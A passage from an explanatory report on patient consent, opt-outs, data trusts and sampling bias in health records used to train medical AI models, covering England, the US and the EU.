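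There were 1,602,910 national opt-outs on 1 July 2018, according to *GPDOO numbers* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group medConfidential that draws on official statistics. The health service sent letters about the new arrangement to people who had already objected, but not to the other 55 million or so.

In 2021 NHS Digital tried again to collect GP records from the whole country, in a scheme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* reports that more than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. Using weekly NHS counts, Tazare et al. (2024) found in *NHS national data opt outs* that the national opt-out rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% in a single month. Ministers postponed the collection and promised not to start until NHS Digital could delete the data of people who opted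 out later and researchers could work on the records in a secure data environment.

Many of these objectors had used the wrong opt-out. Only a type 1 opt-out would have kept their records inside the practice, but NHS England had publicised the national opt-out. medConfidential estimates that national opt-outs more than doubled, while type 1 opt-outs rose by about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3% of patients.

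Many objections remained in place after the plan that provoked them ended. About 3.46 million people (5.6%) had a national opt-out by March 2025, and the rate was 5.7% on 23 June 2026. Because the national opt-out covers every project, objections to one scheme in 2021 still keep people's records out of unrelated research five years later.

A smaller rise in opt-outs followed in 2026, over the American company Palantir. It supplies the NHS Federated Data Platform, software that brings together information from across the health service. In August the health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months, after a rise of about 20,000 when NHS England announced the platform in 2023. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) calculates that 60,000 people are about 0.1% of England's population.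 Frith also wrote that the opt-out rate was below 1% before the 2021 plan, which cannot be right if it was already 2.2% in 2016.

### What the opt-out does not cover

People who opted out because of Palantir have not removed their records from its platform, because the national opt-out covers secondary uses such as research and planning, and NHS England classes the platform's current work as support for direct care. The National Data Guardian explained this in a statement in June 2026, then deleted the passage on 28 July. It said the passage was outside the scope of a statement about contractors' access, so the deletion does not mean that the rule has changed (National Data Guardian, 2026). *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 44,000 people had instead filed objections under data protection law by the end of September. NHS England said it would respond.

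The national opt-out has other exceptions. It does not override a person's explicit consent to a particular study, so someone who joined UK Biobank and later opted out nationally stays in UK Biobank. It also does not stop disclosures required by law or the use of records to control infectious disease. According to medConfidential, NHS England respected type 1 objections but not the national opt-out when it collected GP records for pandemic research. Some of those records later went into Foresight.

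The most important exception to the opt-out for AI developers is anonymised data. NHS policy does not apply the opt-out to data that meets the regulator's anonymisation standard, so a developer may train on the records of people who objected if a custodian judges that nobody could identify them. medConfidential cites a 2022 government-commissioned review by the researcher Ben Goldacre for the view that individual patient records remain identifiable even without names. If that is right, the opt-out should apply to nearly every dataset detailed enough to train a medical foundation model.

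### American hospitals and technology companies

In the United States, federal law lets hospitals supply records to companies without giving patients even a right to object. Hospitals can do this in two main ways, one of which uses records with names attached.

Ascension, a Catholic hospital chain, took this first route in Project Nightingale. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed in November 2019 that Ascension was moving the records of tens of millions of patients in 21 states, including names and dates of birth, to Google's cloud without telling patients or doctors. Under HIPAA, a hospital may share identifiable records with a contractor that helps it run its services, as long as the contractor does not use them for its own purposes. Google said it was following this rule. Federal officials opened an inquiry, although hospitals routinely use the same kind of legal arrangement with ordinary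 software suppliers.

In the second route, the hospital removes direct identifiers from records before they are used. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google the records of adult patients treated up to 2016, without names but with dates of service and doctors' notes. Google used them in research on predicting deaths, readmissions and long stays, and the university received a licence to use the resulting models. Matt Dinerstein, a patient there in 2015, sued in 2019. He argued that Google could identify patients by matching the dates with location data from their phones.

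A federal appeals court ended *Dinerstein v. Google* in July 2023 because Dinerstein had suffered no injury that would let him sue in federal court. The judges reasoned that he had not alleged that Google had tried to identify anyone, and that Google's contract forbade it to try. Like Prismall, he lost before any court had examined the substance of his complaint about the transfer. Patients in both countries therefore depend mainly on regulators, and American regulators have little to enforce once a record counts as de-identified.

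American datasets have since grown. Google's research with the University of Chicago and a second hospital covered about 216,000 hospital stays. In 2025, researchers at Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, described CoMET, a family of models that predict a patient's next medical events. They trained the models on 115 billion events from the de-identified records of 118 million patients, about twice the population of England. The hospitals chose to contribute to Epic's database.

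Some American hospitals offer their own opt-out. For The Markup's *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (2026), the reporter Alex Rosenblat registered as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states and tried to opt out. This was sometimes simple, but at University Hospitals in Ohio it involved a notary, and staff gave her wrong information. In *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out of sharing* (2026), she found that consent forms often cover everything from teaching doctors to training AI, and that a clinic can turn away a patient who won't sign. Her sample is not representative, but it shows that a formal right to object can be of little use to a patient filling in forms before an appointment.

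### The European Health Data Space

The European Union wrote an opt-out into law in its regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in March 2025. The regulation requires hospitals and many other holders of health data to make the data available for secondary use to anyone with a permit from a national access body.

An applicant must give a purpose that the regulation allows, such as public health, official statistics, teaching, or scientific research related to health or care. The regulation counts "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" as part of such research, including algorithms in medical devices and AI systems. Both companies and universities can apply, but the work must aim to benefit the people who will use the results, such as patients and health professionals. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising, setting insurance terms, or making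 decisions that harm the people the data describes.

The permit specifies the data, the purpose and the period, which can be up to ten years. In the secure data environment, records should be anonymised if the purpose allows it, and otherwise have names replaced with codes. Users may download only non-personal data. A table of averages clearly qualifies, but a model that has memorised records might not. Access bodies will have to decide which models users may download, and a strict rule would stop a company from selling a model it had trained.

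People may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may change their minds. An opt-out applies only to permits issued afterwards. If a company receives a ten-year permit in April and a patient opts out in May, the company may keep using the patient's data until the permit ends. Early publicity therefore matters much more than it would if objections took effect at once.

Member states may also pass laws that let public bodies use the data of people who have opted out. The purpose must be public health, policy, statistics or research of important public interest, and the body must have no other timely way of getting the data. A company could use this exception only if it were working for a public authority. Member states may add stricter safeguards for genetic data, so a developer could face different conditions for using genomes in each country.

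The rules on secondary use apply to most health records from 26 March 2029 and to genomic data from 26 March 2031. Until then, national laws govern access.

The European Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The changes would specify that coded data are not personal data for an organisation with no realistic means of identifying the people in them. They would also confirm that AI developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal ground for training. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data. Under either change, a company would still need a permit or another lawful source to obtain hospital records. But the narrower definition would free some companies that already hold coded records from most of the GDPR.

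### What people accept

Surveys regularly find that large majorities approve of health research with patient data. Understanding Patient Data (2026), a British organisation that studies public opinion on the subject, reviewed more than 100 sources. In one survey, 92% of people supported the use of health data for medical research. But in a 2023 survey of 7,100 people, 61% knew "very little" or nothing about what the NHS does with data, so many of those who approve know little about what they are approving.

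Citizens' juries address this problem by informing people before asking their views. In Manchester in 2016, two juries of 17 people each, chosen to resemble the British population, spent three days hearing from experts and debating how far patients should control research on their records. Afterwards, 33 of the 34 supported such research. Of these, 24 preferred an opt-out, six wanted researchers to ask first, and three would have given patients no choice. This is probably the best evidence that informed people can find an opt-out fair, though 34 volunteers are a small group and the juries met before foundation models existed.

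Fewer people support the use of patient data when it is for AI. In May 2026 Understanding Patient Data polled a representative sample of 1,279 people aged 16 and over. *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 45% supported the use of patient data for research, but only 35% supported its use to develop AI and digital tools. Support also varied by type of organisation, with about 46% supporting NHS partnerships with universities, compared with 35% for technology companies. These figures are far below the 92% in the other survey, partly because surveys word their questions differently, so the gaps within the poll are more informative than the levels.

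None of these questions covers a company training a commercial model on NHS records. Only about a third of people support either AI development or technology partnerships, so support for the two together is unlikely to be much higher. Many people are unsure rather than opposed. In the poll, 49% said that their comfort with the use of their own data depended on the situation. Understanding Patient Data finds that people care most about who benefits, and are less willing to share data when the gains seem to go mainly to private interests. The 92% in favour of medical research were answering a different question, so a ministry cannot use that figure to show public support for a commercial licence.

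Some of the poll's results are hard to interpret. Of those who recalled news stories about UK Biobank, 43% said the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data, although the recent coverage included reports of participants' data on sale in China. Some respondents may have been expressing general support for research. The findings on Palantir are easier to believe because they match the recorded rise in opt-outs. Of those who recalled stories about the company, 41% said they were now more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they were not.

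People who opt out are not generally hostile to research or technology. In the same poll, 42% of those who said they had opted out supported using patient data for digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. They were also more likely to use the NHS App. Some may want to refuse only one company or one kind of project, but the opt-out is all-or-nothing.

### Coverage and silence

Supporters of an opt-out argue that an opt-in register of the English population would miss everyone too busy, ill or uninterested to sign up. The national opt-out leaves about 94% of patients in. Supporters also appeal to solidarity, arguing that patients in a public health service benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records, so it is fair to expect them to contribute their own when the risk is small and they can still refuse.

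Solidarity justifies research whose results come back to patients. It is a much weaker justification for letting a company sell a model at any price it chooses, unless the health service gets a reasonable return. The argument also depends on people who stay in the dataset knowing they could leave, and the poll suggests that most do not. In May 2026, 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure.

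Others think they have already opted out. In the poll 27% said they had, but the national opt-out rate in England was 5.6%. Even if none of the 3.3% with a type 1 opt-out were included in that 5.6%, recorded opt-outs would total about 9%, leaving about 18% of people in datasets they believe they have refused. The estimate is rough, because the poll covered the whole United Kingdom and people misremember what they have signed. But a custodian cannot treat the lack of a recorded opt-out as agreement from these people, because they believe they have opted out.

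Understanding Patient Data recommends making the choice easier to find and explaining what it does. Custodians fear that this would lead more people to opt out, and they may be right. medConfidential reports that when pollsters describe the current rules neutrally, nearly half of people say they would opt out. It also found that a few GP practices with very high type 1 opt-out rates seem to be those that ask new patients directly, which NHS England's own registration form does not do. Similarly, in Mackenzie's Mission, far more people made detailed choices when the questions were part of sign-up.

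High coverage may therefore depend partly on not asking. A more open system could still supply a very large training set. If half of England's 57 million people opted out, the remaining 28 million would be four times the number of patients whose data trained Apollo. The more serious problem would be that people who opted out might differ from those who stayed in, making the data less representative. medConfidential calls the harm to research hypothetical and points out that opt-out rates are similar in rich and poor areas. Understanding Patient Data takes the risk of bias more seriously, because 6.4% of women have opted out compared with 5.0% of men, and the rate in London is 7%.

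## Data trusts and data cooperatives, from 2016

England's opt-out lets patients withdraw their records from research or leave them in on whatever terms the custodian has agreed. A patient who would let a company train a model on her records if the NHS could use it cheaply has no way to set that condition. Data trusts and data cooperatives would negotiate such terms for her. Most current thinking about them dates from 2016, but an earlier version of the idea was designed for biobanks.

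### Biobanks as charitable trusts

In 2003 David and Richard Winickoff proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that charitable trusts should run biobanks. In a trust, one person transfers property to trustees, who must manage it for someone else's benefit or, in a charitable trust, for a public purpose. Winickoff and Neumann worked out the legal details in *Towards a Social Contract for Genomics* (2005). Each donor would sign her own trust document, transferring some of her rights over her sample and data to a non-profit foundation. The trustees could not sell samples freely or approve deals in which they had a personal interest.

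Donors would have far more say than UK Biobank's volunteers, who gave up all rights to their samples and have no vote on who uses them. Donors would make up about half of the ethics committee that reviewed each study. They could also elect an advisory committee that could veto any project. The foundation would announce proposed studies in newsletters and online, and donors would have a short time to opt out of each one. They could not leave a study after it began, but they could still withdraw from all future research.

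Critics pointed out that some legal systems do not recognise property in the human body. Winickoff and Neumann replied that a trust needs only the control a person already has over material that a doctor can remove without harming her. One donor's withdrawal would not dissolve the trust, because the foundation would have a separate, revocable arrangement with each person. They said much less about companies, leaving the by-laws to settle what commercial users could keep. The most contested terms of an AI licence would therefore depend on whoever drafted the by-laws.

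By 2005 Winickoff was working with the US Veterans Administration and the University of Utah to apply parts of the model.

### Two meanings of "data trust"

The term "data trust" entered British policy through a government-commissioned review of the AI industry, Hall and Pesenti's *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (2017). In the review, it meant a "repeatable framework of terms and mechanisms" that organisations could use to share data with AI developers. A hospital and a company could set one up without involving patients. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, has since acknowledged in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* that people use the term for different approaches.

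Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, suggested data trusts in a 2016 newspaper article and developed the idea with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix in 2019. Their paper, *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposes that people pool their legal rights over personal data, such as the rights to see it, move it and have it erased, and appoint independent trustees to exercise them. Many trusts would compete for members. One might open its members' data to public research, while another might seek the highest price or take as few risks as possible. Members could switch if they disliked how their trust was run.

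For genomes, they suggest a family trust, in which a woman entrusts her DNA data to trustees for the benefit of her children or other relatives. This would give relatives a legal interest that ordinary consent does not give them, but it would not settle what happens if her sister joins a trust with the opposite policy.

A legal report that the ODI commissioned in 2019 concluded that nobody could hold data in a legal trust, because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that trustees hold rights, and that the law has long let them hold intangible ones. For example, a trustee with money in a bank holds a claim against the bank. Similarly, a trustee could hold a member's right to demand her records without anyone owning the facts in them. This is a good answer to the objection about property, but it only helps if the law allows members to transfer that right to a trustee.

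### What a trustee owes

Most professionals owe a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A trustee's fiduciary duty also requires undivided loyalty. She can draw a salary, but she cannot own shares in a developer she licenses data to. If members sue her, she has to show that she acted loyally and prudently, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim the person suing has to prove fault.

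The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed that technology companies themselves accept fiduciary duties towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company also answers to shareholders, who profit when it makes more use of users' data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

Members of a cooperative make decisions by voting, and a member who loses a vote must accept the result or leave. In a trust the trustees decide, but a single member can ask a court to enforce the terms even if no one else objects. The two can be combined, because a trust's terms may require the trustees to consult members continually. A trust is probably better for people who would rather not be consulted, which seems to include most users of dynamic consent.

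A company's ethics board has only the powers the company gives it. DeepMind appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its NHS work in 2016, and the panel ended when Google took over its health team.

An access committee, like UK Biobank's, applies the biobank's rules to applicants and does not represent participants in a dispute with the biobank. UK Biobank is a charity, so its board has legal duties, but it owes them to the charity's purpose rather than to participants. The Winickoffs' trustees would be in a similar position and could properly accept a licence that helped patients in general but did nothing for donors. Delacroix and Lawrence's trustees could accept such a licence only if their members had chosen terms that allowed it.

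### Licensing data to a developer

Suppose 300,000 people with diabetes form a trust, and a company wants to train a model on their records. No trust has completed such a deal, but the two proposals and ordinary contract law indicate how it would work.

Each member signs the trust document and authorises the trustees to collect her records from her hospital and family doctor. The trustees check that the data is hers to give, which is simple for blood test results but harder for data from a device the whole family uses. The trust's terms might permit health research by companies, forbid any use by insurers, and require a members' committee to approve every model.

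In its application, the company describes the data it wants, the model's purpose, who will be able to use the model, and how it will test the model for memorisation. If the committees approve, the trustees notify members and allow perhaps a month for objections. Under Winickoff and Neumann's rule, members could not then leave until the study ended. A model in use has no obvious end, so the terms would need to treat each retraining as a new study.

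The licence then has to cover the weights separately from the records. Winickoff and Neumann would forbid any use of the data outside the approved study, but a company could comply and still adapt the finished model for another purpose. The trustees could require the company to train the model in a secure data environment and keep the weights there, where hospitals would send queries and receive predictions. They could also forbid further adaptation and require the company to delete the weights when the licence expires. A developer planning to release the weights openly could not accept these conditions.

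The company's fees go first to staff, storage and audits, and the trust's terms determine who gets any surplus.

Suppose the company then adapts the model to help an insurer set prices. The trustees sue for breach of contract, and ask the court to stop the use and order the company to delete the adapted weights. The trust would be in a better position than the Royal Free's patients, whose joint claim failed because the court had to consider the weakest case among them, since it would sue as one party to one contract. Under English law the trust would not have to prove a loss, but without one it might win only a token sum, so the trustees would be wise to agree the payment for a breach in advance.

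The contract would not bind a stranger who obtained a copy of the weights. The trustees might sue the stranger for breach of confidence, but success would be less certain than in a claim under the contract. If the trustees' own carelessness had caused the leak, members could sue them, but Delacroix and Lawrence point out that this is of little use if the trustees cannot pay. They ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance, and who would pay for it.

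### What people have built

The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019 with government support, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich, London. None used health records. Each pilot was a study of whether a trust would be useful and lasted a few months.

The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, followed the stricter meaning. Its *DTI response to DGA consultation* (2021) describes a trust as an organisation in which people pool their data rights and trustees decide on their behalf. The initiative supported two health pilots. One examined whether a trust could look after GP records, a timely question after the mass opt-out of 2021, and the other considered a trust for a planned study of children born in Scotland. Both pilots focused mainly on design and public opinion, and neither is known to have produced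 a training set. Lawrence also co-led a project for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The project's interim report, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit*, consists of a worldwide survey of data trusts and a legal review.

Cooperatives have gone further. MIDATA, founded in Zurich in 2015, runs a platform on which people keep health data in personal accounts. According to MIDATA's *My Data*, account holders can give particular studies access to selected data and can also join the cooperative, which its members control. In March 2026, MIDATA announced a prize for SERO, a suicide prevention app that uses its platform. The company register, as reproduced in Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*, listed MIDATA as active in June 2026. Its method suits individual studies because each person decides what to share with each study. But a developer who wanted a single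 large dataset would have to persuade account holders one by one.

Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, wrote a licence under which people can donate data for health research if the researchers protect their privacy and share the results openly. A university could accept these terms, but a company hoping to sell a closed model might not. No known large model has come from Salus Coop or MIDATA.

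### LunaDNA

LunaDNA, an American company, gave people shares for their health data. It opened in December 2018 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission cleared the plan, as Williams reported in *Co-Op Lets Users Barter DNA and Health Information for Shares*. Despite that headline, LunaDNA was not a cooperative. Under its *Preliminary Offering Circular* (2021), members could vote only to choose a liquidator if the company dissolved without a manager. The circular also removed the fiduciary duties of the managing company, LunaPBC, so members lacked a trustee's loyalty even though LunaDNA had once been named LunaTrust (*Regulation A Offering Circular*, 2022). LunaPBC could rewrite most of the rules by itself, and members' main protection was the right to have their data purged.

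The database was small. By 30 November 2021, LunaDNA had issued 368,392 shares and members had earned another 454,258. Since a whole genome was worth 300 shares, the database could have held at most about 2,740 whole genomes.

LunaDNA raised $2 million at first and $4.6 million in 2019, according to ChainCatcher's *Blockchain genomics company LunaDNA will cease operations on January 31* (2024). LunaDNA's *Semi-Annual Report on Form 1-SA* shows that revenue rose from $39,021 in the first half of 2021 to $214,890 in the first half of 2022. Expenses in the first half of 2022 were $105,802, mostly for storage, administration and compliance, but LunaDNA still owed its manager $171,015 for earlier costs. It had no cash or liquid assets at the end of June 2022, and it closed on 31 January 2024 (RARE Daily's *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024)).

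The drug companies that worked with LunaDNA wanted groups of patients with particular rare diseases. Takeda's project concerned Hunter syndrome, and Biogen's concerned a rare brain disorder. So there was some demand for LunaDNA's services, but it was mostly for finding and following patients rather than for a general training set.

openSNP was a free public database of people's genetic data. Its creator shut it down in 2025 and deleted the data because he feared how authoritarian governments might use it, according to 404 Media's *Open Source Genetic Database Shuts Down to Protect Users From 'Authoritarian Governments'* (2025). He may well have been right, but anyone could have downloaded the data during the previous 14 years, and deleting the original does not erase any copies already made. Trustees with the same fear could have restricted access instead, provided they had never released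 the data openly.

### Data altruism in the European Union

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created a legal status, the "data altruism organisation", for bodies that collect donated data. People and companies can let these organisations use their data for purposes of general interest, such as health care or scientific research, and can be reimbursed only for their costs. The organisations must be non-profit and independent of any commercial business. They must also tell donors how they use the data and let them withdraw consent easily.

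Registration gives donors a supervised recipient for their data, but not a trustee's undivided loyalty or the votes they would have in a cooperative. Few organisations have registered. The first, a Spanish association called DATALOG, collects household data on energy and water. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move the scheme into another law and make registering easier by reducing the paperwork, but registered organisations would still have to persuade people to donate data and developers to apply to use it.

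### Why none has supplied a large model

Recruitment is the most visible obstacle. UK Biobank sent about 9.2 million invitations to recruit its half million volunteers. At that rate, a trust would have to invite roughly 130 million people, nearly twice the population of the United Kingdom, to match the 7.2 million patients whose records trained Apollo. Delacroix and Lawrence expect little interest at first and worry that trusts might help only people who already understand data. They suggest that the state assign anyone who has not chosen a trust to a publicly funded default one, with frequent reminders that they can switch or leave. They compare this to default pension schemes and warn that it is paternalistic.

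A default trust would in effect be an opt-out system in which trustees negotiate for patients. For patients who never make a choice, this is better than the present English system. But the trustees would owe their position to the government rather than to their members, which weakens the claim that trusts work from the bottom up.

Running costs make it hard to start small, because a trust must pay lawyers, security staff and auditors before it has anything to license. Winickoff and Neumann expected governments or charities to provide the initial money and access fees to cover costs later. LunaDNA's accounts suggest that reaching the point where fees cover costs can take longer than investors will wait. Delacroix and Lawrence propose that several trusts share one technical operator, or that records stay where they are while trustees set the terms of use. Either would save money, though the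 second depends on the cooperation of the hospital that holds the records.

The GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for her, but does not provide for handing over her rights to see, move or erase her data. Delacroix and Lawrence want legislation to change this. For now, a member can authorise an agent to request her records, as people in Britain often do through solicitors, but the right remains hers and she can revoke the authority at any time.

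The rights are also weak against a hospital. The right to move data in a usable format applies only where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, and NHS bodies generally rely on public interest instead. A trust could still use the right of access, but the hospital would have a month to reply and could choose the format. Researchers can refuse to erase data if losing it would seriously impair their work. Trustees who threatened to withdraw their members' records from a research project might therefore be unable to do so.

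The greatest obstacle is that hospitals already have the data and can often supply it lawfully without asking patients. A developer has little reason to accept a trust's conditions if a hospital offers the same records on easier terms. If the 300,000 members of the imaginary diabetes trust were all among Apollo's 7.2 million patients and all managed to withdraw, the developer would lose the data of about 4% of those patients. Competition between trusts would weaken their position further, since a developer could choose whichever asked for least. Delacroix and Lawrence expect successful trusts to grow and gain influence. But they also favour letting lawmakers require people to share some health data whatever their trust prefers, which would leave trustees little to negotiate except safeguards.

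Large numbers of objectors can still have political influence. In 2021, a mass opt-out that no trust had organised led ministers to postpone the GP data collection. A trust that could advise a million members to opt out, and later to opt back in, would have a reasonable chance of getting a health service to negotiate.

Trusts and cooperatives are also more useful to developers where no hospital holds the complete data. Patients with a rare disease are often scattered across dozens of hospitals, so an organisation that most of them join can supply data a developer cannot easily get elsewhere. The same is true of symptom diaries and readings from wearable devices. These collections could be useful for adapting an existing model to one disease, even if they are far too small to train a foundation model from scratch.

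## Who is missing from the data, and what it costs the model

A very large training set can still leave out many of the people whose care the model will affect. Who is missing depends partly on how consent is obtained. An opt-in system leaves out everyone who never answers, while an opt-out system leaves out only those who object. How much these gaps matter depends on what the model has to learn, and some models need few people's records.

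### Who volunteers

UK Biobank kept basic details of the 9.2 million people it invited, so researchers can compare those who joined with those who did not. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that 8.3% of people in the least deprived areas took part, against 3.1% in the most deprived. People in their sixties were about three times as likely to join as people in their early forties. Volunteers were also much healthier than average. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below for women.

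Fry and colleagues, who include UK Biobank's chief executive, argue that the data can still reveal what causes disease. If smoking damages the lungs of volunteers, for example, it probably damages everyone else's too.

*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) made this defence look weaker. It compared UK Biobank participants with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census. Among participants, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census. All 21 associations it checked differed between the two sources, and a few were in the opposite direction. In UK Biobank, for example, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely to report poor health than younger people, presumably because older people in poor health tended not to volunteer.

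This problem affects prediction models more than studies of causes, because prediction models estimate how likely an event is as well as what makes it more likely. A model trained on volunteers who die at about half the national rate would greatly underestimate most other people's risk of death, unless its developers recalibrated it.

### Asking compared with not asking

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records and found only one that compared the two systems directly. Australian researchers wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records. They assigned the mothers at random, so that half had to reply to agree and half had to reply to refuse. The researchers could use the records of 21% of the first group and 95.6% of the second. Under opt-in,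 mothers with a university education were over three times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. Under opt-out, education and income made no significant difference.

The gap was unusually wide, probably in part because the researchers asked by post. In the review's opt-in studies, 56.5% of people agreed when asked by post, compared with 90.3% when asked during registration or intake. Much of the effect people attribute to opt-in therefore comes from poor ways of asking, such as by post.

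Opt-in consent can also leave out the sickest patients. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13% of the women without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who had consented. The register did not show whether the women without recorded consent had refused or staff had never asked them. Either way, a training set limited to consenting patients would contain too few advanced cancers.

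Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands abandoned its opt-out in January 2020 and began asking every new patient. An internal check had found that about nine in ten patients did not know researchers could use their records. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, followed 101,437 patients under the new system. Of these, 65.3% consented, 7.9% refused and 26.8% gave no answer. The results varied widely by country of birth:

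| Country of birth | Consented | Refused | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 74% | 7% | 19% |
| Turkey | 48% | 20% | 32% |
| Morocco | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Syria | 44% | 13% | 43% |

Some of these groups are small (376 patients were born in Morocco), and the hospital did not know where another 17,915 patients were born. The differences are still too large to be due to chance. Consent was also lower among patients aged 80 or over (54%), and refusals were higher in the fertility department (17%), where records are especially private.

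In England, opt-out rates also differ between groups, but they are so low that the make-up of the data hardly changes. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) gives rates by ethnicity from outpatient records for 2015–16: 4.61% for Black patients, 2.87% for white patients and 1.91% for Asian patients. At those rates, a Black population that made up 4% of patients would still make up 3.9% of the data. Some of the opt-outs may not have been the patients' own choice. In December 2017, 24 general practices had opt-out rates above 50%, and Piel and colleagues doubt that every patient in the practices with the most extreme rates had asked to opt out.

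By the end of June 2021, after the row over the GP data plan, opt-out rates ranged from 1.4% among children under ten to 6.4% among people in their thirties, and from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham. Tazare et al. found no clear link between opt-out rates and deprivation. They calculated that a study with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer would have a 78% chance if 5% of people opted out at random, and a 71% chance if 20% did.

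They worry more that people do not opt out at random. If anxiety and a rare cancer each made people more likely to object, the remaining records could show a link between the two that does not exist. Researchers cannot check for this because they have no access to the objectors' records. medConfidential replies that England's cancer registry predicted the opt-out would destroy its dataset, and that this did not happen. That is a fair answer to the prediction, but a surviving dataset can still mislead people about particular groups.

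### What weighting can repair

Suppose a minority makes up 100 of every 1,000 people. If 20% of the minority and 60% of the majority opt in, the sample contains 20 minority members and 540 others, and the minority's share falls from 10% to 3.6%. If people are instead included unless they opt out, and 90% of the minority and 95% of the majority stay in, the sample contains 90 minority members and 855 others, and the minority's share is 9.5%.

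Analysts can restore the missing share by giving people different weights. In the opt-in sample, each minority member would count as 2.8 people and each of the others as about 0.93. The minority is then 10% of the weighted total, but the result depends more heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of people in an unweighted sample that would give equally precise results. If *w* is each person's weight, it is

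(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 560² / (20 × 2.8² + 540 × 0.93²) ≈ 500.

So the 560 people count as 500. In the opt-out sample, the same correction would cost less than one person out of 945.

Weighting cannot make results for the minority more precise, because the opt-in sample still contains only 20 of its members. If 30% of those 20 had some condition, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, compared with about nine for the 90 in the opt-out sample. A larger study solves this problem, since a sample a thousand times as large would reduce the opt-in margin to under one point.

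A larger study does not correct bias in who joins from within a group. Suppose 30 of the 100 minority members have diabetes, but only three of the 20 who join do, because healthier people are more likely to volunteer. Weighting counts each of the 20 as 2.8 people, so the group's estimated rate stays at 15% instead of 30%. Enrolling more people on the same terms would make the wrong estimate look more certain.

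Weighting UK Biobank's data loses much more information than in this example. Van Alten and colleagues weighted its participants to match the census on age, education, home ownership, health and other characteristics. This removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables, but the 491,268 participants then gave about as much information as 157,000 representative people, or 32% of the original number. The weights also changed some medical findings. People who took no exercise died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active before weighting and 2.03 times the rate after.

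These weights use only variables that both the biobank and the census recorded. When van Alten and colleagues left out the variables they were testing, the reduction in bias fell to 69%. That figure is probably a better guide for diseases that no census covers. Genetic research is also vulnerable to this bias, because health, income and education affect who volunteers and are common subjects of genetic studies. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* argues that most genetic studies do not consider the problem.

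### Ancestry and genetic prediction

The gaps are widest in genome-wide association studies, which search the genome for variants linked to a disease or trait. In 2016 Alice Popejoy and Stephanie Fullerton found that 81% of participants in these studies were of European ancestry. Segun Fatumo and colleagues put the European share at about 86% in 2021 and the African share at about 1%.

Researchers use the results to calculate polygenic scores, which estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a disease or trait:

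score = Σ *β*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the number of copies of variant *j* that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *β*ⱼ is the estimated effect of each copy. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves, but people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that has one. The strength of this link differs between populations, so a *β* estimated in Europeans may be wrong for people of African ancestry. Variants that are common in Africa but rare in Europe may be missing from the score.

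In 2019, Alicia Martin and colleagues found that, for 17 traits, polygenic scores built from European data were on average about 37% less accurate for people of South Asian ancestry, 50% less accurate for people of East Asian ancestry and 78% less accurate for people of African ancestry. Adding more Europeans would not close such gaps. A 2022 study of height led by Loïc Yengo combined data on 5.4 million people, about three-quarters of them of European ancestry, and left little for more European samples to add about the common variants that affect height. The variants it found explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only 10–20% among others.

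Missing ancestries also affect the diagnosis of rare diseases. A laboratory looking for the cause of a child's illness first discards variants that are common in healthy people. If a database contains few people of the child's ancestry, harmless variants look rare and remain possible causes. Genomics England's *More diverse genomic datasets could improve equity in rare conditions diagnoses* describes a 2026 study of how ancestry affects the choice of variants to investigate in over 29,000 people with rare conditions. The study concluded that more diverse data could make diagnoses more accurate for everyone.

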